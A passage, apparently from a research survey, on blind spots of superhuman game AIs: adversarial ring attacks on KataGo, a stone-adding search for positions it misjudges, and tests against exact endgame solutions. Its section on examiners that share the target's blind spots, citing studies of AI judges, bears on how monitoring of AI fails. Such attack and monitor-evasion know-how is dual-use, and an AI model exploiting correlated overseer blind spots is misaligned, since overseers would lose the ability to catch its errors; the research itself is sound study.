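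All of these networks fail by the standard of human robustness, since an amateur, according to Tseng and colleagues, would find the right defence virtually every time. The nine rounds look better by the other two standards. The repair weakened ordinary play only a little: at 4,096 visits the unrepaired network won 66% of the games between the two, and both are far stronger than any person. More search also made attacks harder to train. When KataGo used four times as many visits, the adversary with the bamboo joints needed slightly more than four times as much training to succeed, mostly because the training games took longer to play, and its progress then stalled.

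The final KataGo may still be vulnerable at 4,096 visits to an outsider who lacks the intermediate versions. The ninth adversary trained against at most 512 visits but still won often at 65,536, so some traps work even against deep search. Stalled training is also weak evidence of safety, because the original adversary's progress had stalled too before it abruptly learned to beat deep search.

### Why networks misjudge rings

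David Wu, KataGo's main developer, traced the weakness to the way its network passes information across the board. The network is convolutional, so each layer mainly combines the values at one point with those at neighbouring points. To judge whether a group will live, the network must account for the group's liberties, the empty points next to it. Wu suggested that the network learns a local rule that passes information about liberties from stone to stone.

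In a simplified version of such a rule, each stone passes on the number of liberties counted so far, plus any new ones of its own. The count is correct along an open chain because it stops at the last stone. In a closed ring with two liberties, it returns to its starting point and adds the same two again, reaching four after the second time round. A group in danger of capture would then appear safe. Large rings are rare, so by Wu's estimate the rule would work in more than 99.9% of cases, and training would do little to correct it. He was over 70% confident in the general idea, though not in the details.

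In the online discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu argued that the ring itself must be the cause, because KataGo can solve comparable problems that don't involve a large ring. Tests by Wang and colleagues on edited positions and on units inside the network support this, but they don't show whether the network counts anything twice.

If convolution were responsible, a network without it should be safer, so Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer. It divides the board into patches of two by two points, and in every layer each patch can directly use information from every other patch. The transformer learned entirely from self-play and won two of three games against professionals. They estimated that, at 65,536 visits, it was slightly stronger than the best human in history.

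At that setting, the transformer lost 78% of its games to a retrained version of the original adversary. The retraining took a lot of compute, 409 GPU-days compared with 563 for training the transformer itself. But the original adversary won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits without any retraining, although it had never played a transformer and loses to human amateurs. The researchers also built a ring position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black wins. With 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they swapped one stone to open the ring, its estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right.

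This result rules out convolution as a necessary cause, but not the rest of Wu's explanation, because a transformer may also learn a local rule if the rule works in nearly all of its training games. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might do better, but they doubt that a few more layers would help, since theirs failed even on small boards. In 2024, another group published a network that combines convolution with a transformer. It was more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable.

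Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause. In games against itself, a program that can't detect when a ring is in danger won't attack its opponent's rings, so it never learns to defend its own. In their experiments, both the transformer and a convolutional network trained for comparison became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger. This result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because none of the experiments replaced self-play. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using the method behind DeepNash, which approximates an equilibrium in the board game Stratego.

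A shortage of rings in training can't be the whole explanation, because KataGo played nearly a fifth of its games during the nine rounds against opponents that attacked rings. It learned each version of the attack without learning what the versions had in common. The examples may have lacked variety, since the adversary in a given round tended to use one kind of ring. Tseng and colleagues propose more efficient ways of finding attacks, so that a program could train on many more kinds at once.

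### Wins by human players

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversaries' games and then tried to repeat the attacks without a computer's help. He succeeded with the ring attacks, which showed that they did not depend on details too fine for a person to reproduce. They could have, because an adversary can query KataGo's network thousands of times in a game.

Pelrine beat the December network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with the large oblong ring. With the narrower version, which has a fixed arrangement of stones inside the ring, he needed more than 20 attempts to win at 512 visits. The transformer was the easiest to beat, although it used 65,536 visits. With the gift attack, he won only when KataGo used a single visit and failed repeatedly at 256 and 512.

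The gift attack is hard for a person to carry out because KataGo must search enough to rate the gift highly, but not enough to find what happens two moves later. A ring trap has no such limit because its decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture, so a person facing a deeper search can prepare the trap further ahead.

Ke Jie, the Chinese professional who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can now beat the strongest programs by feigning weakness. The Chinese news item *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (三言财经, 2026) reports his explanation that people first used very weak programs against strong ones, then found that humans could do the same. The human plays chaotically, the program follows along, and this gradually wears it down. Ke said that the method can work even when the program starts with nine extra stones, and that he would certainly have beaten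 AlphaGo if he had known about it.

His description matches the history of the cyclic attack, but the item contains no game record, so it is weaker evidence than Pelrine's games. Chaotic play is also not enough by itself, as Pelrine's many failed attempts show. We don't know whether the cyclic attack would have worked against AlphaGo, but it is plausible, since the attack works against several other programs built on similar principles.

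A month earlier, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo 2–1 in Seoul by playing well. He received two extra stones at the start of every game and had five hours to think. KataGo ran on four graphics cards, had 20 seconds per move and was not allowed to calculate during Shin's turns. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) reports that Shin lost the first game because of a slight mistake at move 90. His win in the second game made him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, according to 천's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026).

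Shin planned to avoid fights and protect his head start, which 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values at about 17 points. He won the second game by 4.5 points, so KataGo had made up about 12. KataGo also made up 7 points in the third game, its other loss. Shin began that game 18.5 points ahead with an estimated 99% chance of winning and won by 11.5, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

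If the 99% estimate was right, KataGo's position was theoretically lost before its first move, so it could have lost without making an error. Shin only had to make sure that his mistakes lost less than the handicap had given him. His win was remarkable, since KataGo had beaten other professionals overwhelmingly at the same handicap, but it is not evidence of a blind spot.

In the handicap that Ke described, the program starts nine stones ahead instead. If it loses, it must have thrown away a won game, and if its opponent was feigning weakness, it probably misjudged something badly. Shin's estimated chances wavered in the middle of the second game, and he thought for a while that he would lose, so KataGo may have had a winning position and lost it. That would be a true error, but a single lost chance is not enough to establish a blind spot, which is a kind of position that a program misjudges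 repeatedly.

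## Errors judged by a stronger program and by human amateurs

The result of a game doesn't show which move was wrong, so Lan and colleagues looked for errors in single positions. They searched for boards on which a strong Go program picks a plainly bad move, although it picks a good one on an almost identical board. They point out that people can't reliably judge such programs, so they leave most of the judging to a stronger program.

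### Target, examiner and verifier

Their method involves three players:

- The target is the agent under test.
- The examiner is a stronger program whose estimates stand in for the truth. Here it is KataGo with 800 visits per move.
- The verifier is a much weaker player, such as a human amateur, who must be able to confirm the error.

A computer finds the errors by comparing the target with the examiner. The human verifier would be far too slow to take part in this search, so the conditions for counting an error have to be strict enough that a person can usually confirm what the computer finds. A weaker verifier makes the task harder, because fewer errors are simple enough to meet those conditions.

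The search starts from an ordinary position s in a recorded game. An altered position s′ is an adversarial state if it meets three conditions:

1. It differs from s by at most two added stones.
2. It is equivalent to s, with the same player to move and the same prospects, and the verifier can confirm this.
3. The target acts correctly in s and wrongly in s′, and the verifier can confirm this too.

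The one-step attack adds a single stone, and the two-step attack adds one stone of each colour. Both attacks append two moves to the game record so that the same player is still to move. In the one-step attack, one of these moves is a pass.

### Stones that change nothing

Let V(s) be the examiner's estimate of the chance, between 0 and 1, that the player to move will win. An added stone is "meaningless" if it changes this estimate by at most 0.1 while the turn stays with the same player. In the two-step attack, each stone must pass this test alone, and the two together must satisfy

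|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1.

Lan and colleagues also allowed stones only in areas that KataGo firmly assigned to one player. A stone there usually achieves nothing, and people can see this quickly.

The test measures only the chance of winning, so an added stone can pass it and still gain points. In one example, the added stone captured an enemy stone, but the gain was too small to affect the result. An added stone could also change which move is best without changing the chance of winning. If the target then chose a different move, that would not be a mistake, so the definition of an error has to exclude this case.

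### What counts as an error

A value attack tries to spoil the target's estimate of its chances, v. It succeeds if

|v(s) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15 and |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ η,

where the threshold η is 0.5 or 0.7 in the main experiments. The target must be roughly right about the original board and badly wrong about the altered one.

A policy attack tries to change the target's move. Call its choice A on the original board and B on the altered one, and let Q(s, A) be the examiner's estimate of the chance of winning after move A. The attack succeeds if

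- |Q(s, A) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15, so A is a good move on the original board;
- |Q(s′, B) − V(s′)| ≥ η, so B is a bad move on the altered board;
- |Q(s′, A) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1, so A is still good on the altered board;
- |Q(s, B) − V(s)| ≥ η, so B would have been bad on the original board too.

The second condition measures how much value an action loses, using the examiner's estimates in place of the unknown Q*. The last two ensure that the added stones haven't changed which of the two moves is better. They also help the verifier, who can compare the same good move and the same bad move on both boards. With η = 0.5, B need not turn a won game into a lost one, since after a fall from 0.99 to 0.49 the game is still open by the examiner's estimate.

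The examiner may itself go wrong on the altered board, so Lan and colleagues give it a hint. It plays its own best move from s on the altered board, estimates the opponent's chance of winning afterwards, and uses

max(V(s′), 1 − opponent's chance after the hint).

In an example with invented numbers, Black is to move, and the examiner estimates Black's chance of winning at 0.92. The target chooses A. After the computer adds a white stone and a black stone, the target chooses B. The examiner at first overlooks A on the altered board and estimates Black's chance at only 0.40, so the two boards don't look equivalent. The hint makes it try A, after which it estimates White's chance at 0.11, so it revises Black's chance to 0.89.

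| Requirement | Estimates | Difference | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White stone alone is meaningless | 0.92 and 0.91 | 0.01 | at most 0.1 |
| Black stone alone is meaningless | 0.92 and 0.93 | 0.01 | at most 0.1 |
| The boards are equivalent | 0.92 and 0.89 | 0.03 | at most 0.1 |
| A is good on the original board | 0.90 and 0.92 | 0.02 | at most 0.15 |
| B is bad on the altered board | 0.20 and 0.89 | 0.69 | at least η |
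| A is good on the altered board | 0.89 and 0.89 | 0 | at most 0.1 |
| B is bad on the original board | 0.22 and 0.92 | 0.70 | at least η |

The attack succeeds with η = 0.5 and narrowly fails with η = 0.7.

### Searching a game from the end

A game lasts about 300 moves, and an average position has about 150 legal moves. Testing each possible stone with an examiner that uses 800 visits would take 300 × 150 × 800, or 36 million, network evaluations. Testing pairs of stones would add to this total. Lan and colleagues reduce this work in two ways.

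Lan and colleagues first search for meaningless stones by working backwards from the last position. A stone that still gains something late in the game would probably have gained something earlier too, when the area was less settled. So once the examiner has found a stone meaningful, the computer can normally skip checking it at all earlier positions. The researchers prove this rule under assumptions that hold in most Go positions, for instance that an extra stone never hurts its owner.

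The second saving is a filter for value attacks. A successful attack needs v(s′) to be at least η away from V(s′), and V(s′) must lie within 0.1 of V(s). It follows that

|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ η − 0.1.

The computer can check this without running the examiner on the altered board. Take V(s) = 0.92 and η = 0.5 again. If the target estimates its chance on an altered board at 0.70, the difference is 0.22, which is below 0.4, so the computer discards the board. If the target's estimate is 0.25, the difference is 0.67, so the computer runs the examiner. This check discards more than 99% of the altered boards. In value attacks on KataGo's network with η = 0.5, the computer needed an average of 6,152 evaluations by the target and 68 by the examiner. For policy attacks, the computer first checks whether the new move would have been bad on the original board.

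### Success with and without search

Lan and colleagues attacked four programs of the AlphaZero type, KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI, on 99 games. Some games were between programs, some between human professionals, and some between human champions and AlphaGo Master, a version of AlphaGo. An attack on a game succeeds if it finds at least one adversarial state, and an average game offers about 600,000 altered boards to try. A high success rate therefore means that most games have positions close to a board the program gets wrong, not that the program errs often. The table gives the success rates against the networks without search when the attack can add up to two stones.

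| Program | Value, η = 0.5 | Value, η = 0.7 | Policy, η = 0.5 | Policy, η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100% | 94% | 92% | 82% |
| Leela Zero | 98% | 84% | 97% | 93% |
| ELF OpenGo | 100% | 87% | 97% | 88% |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 96% | 89% |

Playing strength did not predict how well a network's value function resisted attack. KataGo wins more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero, but the attack with η = 0.5 needed six times as many evaluations to fool Leela Zero's value function as to fool KataGo's.

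Search helps, though not immediately. Lan and colleagues tested KataGo with different numbers of visits on 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games, using η = 0.5.

| KataGo's visits per move | Value attack | Policy attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

In one of these games, KataGo with 50 visits plays a move that kills a large white group. After the computer adds two pointless stones at the edge of the board, KataGo instead rescues four stones of its own and lets the white group live. KataGo's network gives the killing move such a low probability that 50 visits are not enough to find it.

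The rates in the last row correspond to 11 and 13 games, so they are rough. A measured rate of 68% is compatible with a true rate of about 43% to 87%. The paper's abstract gives 58% as the share of games in which KataGo plays a losing move, but in the results that figure is for value attacks. It is also unclear whether the target was superhuman at this setting. Lan and colleagues note that MuZero, a later DeepMind program, was superhuman with 50 visits, but Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they attacked needs about 128 visits to be superhuman.

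The fall in the success rate also has two possible explanations. KataGo may correct its errors as it searches more, or it may only become more like the examiner, which is KataGo with 800 visits. An attack on KataGo can find only errors that KataGo would correct with a longer search and a hint. If the target also used 800 visits, it would differ from the examiner in little except the hint, so the success rate would probably be low even if the two shared many errors.

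One-sided games were harder to attack. When two KataGo versions of very unequal strength played each other, the one-step policy attack with η = 0.7 failed in all 20 games. Lan and colleagues suggest that the winner of such a game is too obvious for the network to misjudge, and most mistakes also won't lose the game for a player who is far ahead.

They repeated the experiment in NoGo, a relative of Go in which captures are illegal and a player without a legal move loses. NoGo has no human experts, so they used an older tree-search program as the verifier. This program judges positions by simulating games and has no neural network. It had lost all 1,000 games against the target, the network of an AlphaZero-type agent, but in 10 of 20 games the computer found an error by the target that the verifier could confirm. Because the verifier works so differently from the target and the examiner, it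 is less likely to share their blind spots.

### The objection about move history

Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the most recent moves as well as the board, and the added moves imply that KataGo has just played a pointless stone or passed, which it would hardly do in a real game. They add that an attacker who can choose KataGo's moves has easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

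This is a good argument against using the method to win games, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike adversarial policies, their method cannot steer a program into the states it finds. It is a weaker argument against treating the errors as evidence about KataGo's judgement, because the best move in Go depends on where the stones are and hardly ever on the order in which they were played (the rules against repeating a position are the exception). A person who first sees the board halfway through a game can still see which group matters.

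Lan and colleagues' results suggest that the move history explains some of the errors. They noticed that the networks often depended too much on the last move. In the example with the white group, KataGo's network finds the killing move without any search if the record ends with a nearby white move. They therefore averaged the network's policy for the real order of moves with its policy for a changed order with a different move last. This reduced the attack's success rate against KataGo's network from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two.

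At least one error thus survived in 17 of the 19 games. But the reordered games still contain the pointless moves, so the network still receives an improbable history, and this test cannot separate the effect of the board from that of the history. According to the comments in its example configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, KataGo has a setting that makes it ignore the moves that led to a position. The setting is on by default when KataGo analyses a game but off when it plays, and the comments suggest it for positions that KataGo didn't choose to reach. Repeating the attack with the setting on would show how many errors come from the board alone.

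### What the amateurs could confirm

Lan and colleagues drew 100 examples at random from all their experiments and showed them to three amateurs, whose grades were 2 kyu, 3 dan and 5 dan. Kyu grades count down to 1 as players improve, and dan grades then count up, so even the weakest of the three was an experienced player. One version of the paper calls the errors obvious to beginners, but no beginners took part in the study, so it can't establish that.

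The amateurs first judged whether the added stones were meaningless. They confirmed this quickly for 90% of the examples, and for the rest after longer thought and discussion. They then judged the moves from the policy attacks, with both boards and both of the target's choices in front of them. When the target was a network without search, they agreed in every case that the new move threw away a won game. When the target used search, they could confirm only 70% of the errors. (The abstract gives 90% as the share of examples with an obviously inferior move, but in the study this figure belongs to the added stones.)

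The proposed explanation is that a program that looks ahead avoids the clearest mistakes, so its remaining mistakes are subtle. In one example that the amateurs could not confirm, White should save a group of stones, but a program with 100 visits plays elsewhere and the whole group dies. This outcome is hard for a person to foresee.

If the pattern continues, people will be able to confirm fewer of the errors that stronger agents still make. This is plausible because the short look-ahead a person needs to confirm a mistake is also enough for the program to avoid it. However, the evidence is a single comparison between networks and programs that search lightly. The decline also need not be steady, since the cyclic attack produces errors that amateurs can confirm even when KataGo searches millions of positions per move.

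The remaining 30% could be real errors that are too subtle for amateurs to see, or the examiner could be wrong and the target's move fine. The study had no judge stronger than the examiner, so its results don't show which explanation is right. Stronger human players might settle some of the cases.

A sample of 100 examples also leaves a lot of uncertainty. Lan and colleagues don't report how many of them came from programs with search. If 20 did, the amateurs confirmed 14, and the true share of such errors they could confirm could be from about 46% to 88%. If 50 did, the range would be about 55% to 82%. The amateurs confirmed every error by networks without search, but if that result rests on 50 examples, they might still be unable to confirm up to about 6% of such errors.

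The amateurs also knew which move was supposed to be the mistake, and Lan and colleagues mention no control examples in which both moves were good, so it is unclear how often the amateurs would have "confirmed" an error that didn't exist. The results don't show how much successful verification depends on the verifier's strength, because there were only three amateurs and the paper doesn't list their answers separately.

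### When the examiner has the same blind spot

An examiner reveals an error only if it doesn't make the same error. KataGo typically overlooks the cyclic attack until shortly before the capture, even with 4,096 visits, so an examiner with 800 visits would presumably agree with the target. The difference |v − V| would then be close to zero, and the method would count the target as correct.

A hint would not help in such a case. It comes from the examiner's own search on the original board, and if the threatened ring is already there, that search probably misses the danger too. Hints can correct only the errors that the added stones cause.

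How many errors escape depends on how strongly the two programs' errors are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for two judges who each give a yes-or-no verdict. If they err with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

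Suppose the target misjudges the winner in 2% of positions and the examiner in 1%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.02% of positions, and the examiner misses 1% of the target's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in about 0.72% of positions, and the examiner misses 36% of the target's errors. The examiner's own error rate is 1% in both cases, so testing it alone would not reveal the correlation.

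Programs that learn by self-play tend to share errors, so an examiner of a different design may be no safer. For example, the vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained shared KataGo's weakness. In the online discussion *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an experienced Go player wrote that all current programs based on neural networks badly misjudge the same final positions. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) reports similar errors in tic-tac-toe on a 4 × 4 board, a game small enough for a computer to work out the true result. Three separately trained AlphaZero models all badly misjudged the same 10,000-plus positions.

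Language models that judge other language models raise the same problem. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same claims, reading each verdict from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. These results may not apply to Go, but they give no reason to expect that a stronger or differently built examiner will err independently.

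A judging program that shares a design with some players can also distort comparisons between them and others. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) judges human and computer moves against KataGo with 1,000 visits. By this standard, other programs erred 2.1% of the time in contested positions, and professionals 4.4%. The paper warns that the standard may favour programs built like KataGo.

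### Mistakes by the examiner

An examiner can also judge a correct move to be an error. This is a particular risk when the target is the better player, because the examiner may fail to recognize a good move. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models used as judges underrated models more accurate than themselves. Lan and colleagues largely avoid the problem by giving the examiner far more visits than the target, but nobody can do this for the strongest program at its strongest setting.

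A search of 800 visits is not always enough, either. KataGo's developer trained a version of it for a week on a famous Go problem from a collection of 1713, on which earlier programs had failed almost completely. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, even this version sometimes needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on what seemed to be the right moves. The problem contains highly unusual shapes, and an adversary is likely to look for unusual positions too.

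KataGo can also misjudge a position after millions of visits. The website *KataGo Opening Books* collects KataGo's analysis of openings on small boards. On an 8 × 8 board, KataGo sometimes rated a line as an even game after millions of visits and later as lost. An update in February 2026 corrected various blind spots on the 9 × 9 board, and some of these corrections changed a supposed draw into a win or a loss.

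KataGo found many of these mistakes because its search excludes the top move after choosing it, then examines the next best ones. This works like a broader kind of hint, since it doesn't depend on having found the right move on a similar board. An examiner could use the same technique, but it would require many more evaluations. For some endgames, an exact solver can replace the examiner, as in an experiment by Husna and Müller (2025).

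### Errors that the conditions leave out

The conditions that make errors easy to check also exclude some errors. Lan and colleagues tested a two-step policy attack on KataGo's network with η = 0.7 in 79 games. The attack succeeded in 70 games when the added stones had to lie within settled territory, and in all 79 when they could lie outside it. In nine games, the examiner could identify an error only without this restriction, which was meant to help people check the result.

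They also left out positions where the examiner's network and its own search differed by more than 0.1, which are difficult for KataGo itself. Like the attacks on observations, the method misses errors that the target makes without any alteration. Amateurs could therefore probably confirm a smaller share of all KataGo's errors than of those the method selects.

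## Errors measured against exact solutions

A program used to judge an agent's moves may have the same blind spots as the agent. An exact solution avoids this problem by giving the result of a position when both sides play perfectly. Computers have found such solutions for small games and for the endgames of some larger ones. In a solved position, every move is provably right or wrong, even if no person understands why.

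Most studies of this kind count a move as an error only if it changes the result under perfect play. In chess, this includes moves that turn a win into a draw or a draw into a loss, but not moves that only delay a win.

### Endgame tables and solvers

Chess gets simpler as players capture pieces. An endgame table covers every legal position with a given set of pieces and gives the result of each. A computer builds it backward from finished games:

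1. It marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move.
2. It marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. It marks a position as lost if the player has legal moves and all of them lead to positions that are won for the opponent.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the computer builds the smaller tables first. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free tables for seven pieces, including the kings, according to revoof's announcement on the chess site Lichess, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. In the slides for their talk *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, Haque, Husna and colleagues describe the strategies in such tables as far beyond human understanding.

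Go doesn't get simpler in this way, because players keep adding stones. Computers can solve it exactly only on small boards and in endgames that split into independent areas. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, used a solver for such endgames that works by decomposition:

1. The solver finds the stones and territories that are already safe. These separate the areas that the players are still contesting.
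2. It searches each area on its own and calculates a value that records what either player can gain by moving there, now and later.
3. It compares the available moves by their incentive, which measures how much a move improves the player's position. If one incentive is better than all the others, the move is optimal.
4. Sometimes neither of two incentives is better in every situation. The solver then searches the remaining candidate moves to the end.

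Five areas with 1,000 possible positions each can form 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, combinations, but the solver only has to examine 5,000 local positions before comparing the moves. It can solve endgames that last more than 60 moves.

### Chess programs in solved endgames

Leela Chess Zero is a strong public chess program modeled on AlphaZero. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested it on every three- and four-piece endgame position where the choice of move could change the result. The table gives the number of errors in the four-piece endgames. The figures for 1,600 simulations come from Haque's thesis of the same title (2021).

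| Endgame | Positions | Network alone | 400 simulations | 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |

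In positions with a king and one pawn on each side, the network alone erred 0.44% of the time. A search with 400 simulations reduced this to 0.009%, and one with 1,600 simulations, which is still a light search, reduced it to about 0.0011%. An early network from the same training run erred in 10% of these positions without search and in 0.9% with 400 simulations. Training and search both greatly reduced the error rate.

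Some of the errors may come from how the test supplies positions. Leela's network normally receives the preceding positions along with the current one, but an endgame table contains no move history.

Haque and colleagues sorted the positions by decision depth to find out where the network makes mistakes. For a won position, this is the number of moves by both players until checkmate. For a drawn position, it is the number of moves until checkmate after the losing move that delays it longest. The network erred more often at depths with few positions, even when checkmate was only a few moves away.

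This may be because such positions are rare in training too, so errors there add little to the average error that training minimises. However, the researchers counted positions in the table, not in Leela's training games, and a depth with few positions may also be unusual in other ways. Haque found no relationship between the number of similar positions and the errors that remained after a search of 400 simulations. Those errors occurred only at greater depths, where a small search can't reach the end of the game.

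Search sometimes replaces a correct move with a wrong one. In one won position, the network gave a probability of 35.6% to the winning pawn move and 34.8% to a king move that only draws, but it valued the position after the king move slightly higher. As visits accumulate, the search relies more on values and less on the policy's probabilities, so it chose the king move at 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations. After about 2,200 simulations, it reached positions that the network rated as clearly won, and from 2,700 on it chose the pawn move.

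A much longer search can fail too. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish, another leading chess program, in which White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela searched more than a million positions without finding the checkmate. Zhou and Riis call this a blunder, although it changed the result only if the move Leela played gave up the win. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which skips lines that it can prove won't affect its choice of move. This method would typically find such a checkmate almost at once.

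Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared the two programs without search on 17 endgames with three to five pieces. Stockfish's network, which is much smaller than Leela's, erred in 1.47% of the won positions and 1.67% of the drawn ones. Leela's erred in 1.32% and 1.07%. The researchers set both programs to a rating of 2850, the highest setting Stockfish offered, so they may do better at full strength.

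These averages cover endgames with very different error rates. Stockfish's network made no errors with a rook against a bare king, but erred in 9.6% of the drawn positions with a queen against a rook. With a queen and rook against a single pawn, White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the won positions that the network misplayed, compared with 57.5% of those that it played correctly. Its error rate was therefore about five times as high when the pawn was under attack. Since people rarely miss the chance to capture such a pawn, they could probably recognise many of these errors without a table. In most other endgames, the network made fewer errors when White was attacking the pawn.

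### KataGo against the Go solver

Husna and Müller tested KataGo on 22 endgame problems that the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe published in 1994. White moves first in each problem and wins by half a point if both sides play perfectly. The researchers also used modified versions, in which safe stones separate the areas so that the solver can handle them. They made more positions by letting the solver play nine of these problems to the end and by removing areas from another. The table gives the share of positions in which KataGo chose a correct move, averaged over five runs.

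| Test set | Positions | Network alone | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The gap between 73.6% and 98.3% mostly reflects how hard the positions are. The original problems have only one or two correct moves, while many of the later positions have four to ten. Perfect games also get easier as the players settle one area after another. The 126 positions come from only nine games, so they are far from independent.

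KataGo then played against the solver, starting from won positions in the perfect games. It won 90.8% of these games with 500 visits per move. (The slides of the talk list 109 wins in 120 games, which is also 90.8%, but with 100 visits.) The success rate per game can be well below the rate per move, because one error is enough to lose. A player with a 98.3% chance of finding each correct move will find six in a row only about 90% of the time.

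More search did not reliably help. When Husna and Müller doubled the number of visits ten times, from 100 to 102,400, the strong network's success rate first rose and then fell. In one modified problem, KataGo settled on a winning move after about 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. Its estimates for several losing moves stayed high throughout, so it did not distinguish them from the winning moves.

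Another problem has a single winning move. KataGo never chose it, even with more than 200,000 visits, and instead switched between three losing moves. It estimated White's chance of winning at about a third, although White wins with perfect play.

Husna and Müller trace many of the errors to long corridors, narrow strips of open points where several moves have nearly the same value. KataGo's network has not learned to rank these moves exactly, and it often chooses to capture a stone when another move is worth slightly more. The exact ranking matters here because half a point decides these problems. Training may have done little to teach it, since most games don't depend on half a point. In positions from the perfect games where one incentive was clearly best, KataGo with 100 visits found a winning move 97.6% of the time but the move with the best incentive only 85% of the time.

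### Superhuman and perfect play

A superhuman agent need not be perfect, that is, able to choose a correct move in every legal position. Zhou and Riis draw a related distinction between a champion, which gets the best possible result against any opponent from the starting position, and an expert, which plays correctly in every position that can arise. A champion can avoid the positions it would misplay if its opponent can't force it into them.

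They illustrate this with Nim. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose the game starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by removing the heap of two. After that, every move removes exactly one heap, so neither player can change the result. A champion needs to know only this first move. But in a position with the heap of two and an unknown number of heaps of one, the right move depends on whether that number is odd or even, so an expert has to be able to tell which it is.

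Leela, Stockfish and KataGo are strong public programs, but researchers have also trained small agents on solved games to study how agents fall short of perfect play. Kong, Ram and Yu did this for Connect Four and Chomp in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026). In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid, which removes that square and everything below it and to its right. The player who takes the top-left square loses.

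On square boards, the agent made no errors in the sample games. Its moves follow a simple strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. This doesn't work on a rectangular board, because the arms have different lengths. The table gives the results of 60 games that the standard agent played against itself in each of three harder settings.

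| Game | Games without an error | Moves that matched the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 0 of 60 | 60.9% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 0 of 60 | 47.4% |
| Connect Four | 0 of 60 | 78.5% |

The Connect Four results overstate the number of true errors, because the solver also gave lower scores to slower wins and faster losses. Even so, in a sample game the agent turned a won game into a lost one on its first move by not playing the middle column, which is the only winning opening.

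These agents trained on only 7,000 to 14,000 games each, and Kong and colleagues compare them with solvers rather than human players. The results therefore don't show how often a superhuman agent errs. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), the largest Connect Four networks approached perfect play, so the zero in the table probably doesn't reflect a limit of the method itself.

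Kong and colleagues also trained a version that received hints from the solver about which moves were best. It played all 60 games against itself on the 10 × 11 board without an error. But when the researchers tested it on positions reached by random moves, it found a correct move in only 29 of 35. An opponent who made unusual moves might have reached the positions that it misplayed.

The experiments also showed how self-play can produce false training values. In 14% of the Connect Four positions that were lost for the player to move, that player went on to win because the opponent made a mistake. Training on the results would label these lost positions as won.

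### Why Nim is hard to learn

Nim has an exact rule that a person can apply with pencil and paper. Write the size of each heap in binary and count the ones in every column. If all the counts are even, the player to move is lost against perfect play. Otherwise, the winning move is one that makes them all even. Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
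| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
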